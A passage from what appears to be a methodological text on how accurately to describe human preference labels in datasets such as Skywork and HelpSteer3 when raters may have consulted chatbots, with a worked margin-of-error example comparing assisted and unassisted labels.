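Even the weakest claim could describe at most about 2% of the pairs that Skywork kept, so it is too strong for some well-documented data. An accurate description of the verified pairs would be "Trained raters made the final choice and could consult chatbots." For HelpSteer3, it would be "Raters made the choice under a ban on language models", which leaves open whether everyone obeyed the ban.

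"Unassisted raters reach the same result" is the most useful claim for a project that wants to keep its assistant, because it can be true even if every rater saw suggestions. The running example doesn't support this claim, because assisted and unassisted labels match the suggestion at different rates (60% against 80%). A developer who makes the claim has to give a margin of error. Suppose 1,470 assisted and 1,470 unassisted labels each match the suggestion 60% of the time. The developer could then write that the two rates agree to within about 3.5 points, which is the 95% margin of error on their difference.

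That sentence would describe the dataset but not any single label, since the two rates can be equal even when individual labels switch in both directions. Supporting it would also require a supervised control sample, because secret chatbot use in the control group would bring the rates closer together.

No entry in the table would justify a developer's claim that the public prefers its model's answers. That claim would also require raters who represent the public, and Skywork had fewer than 20 raters.
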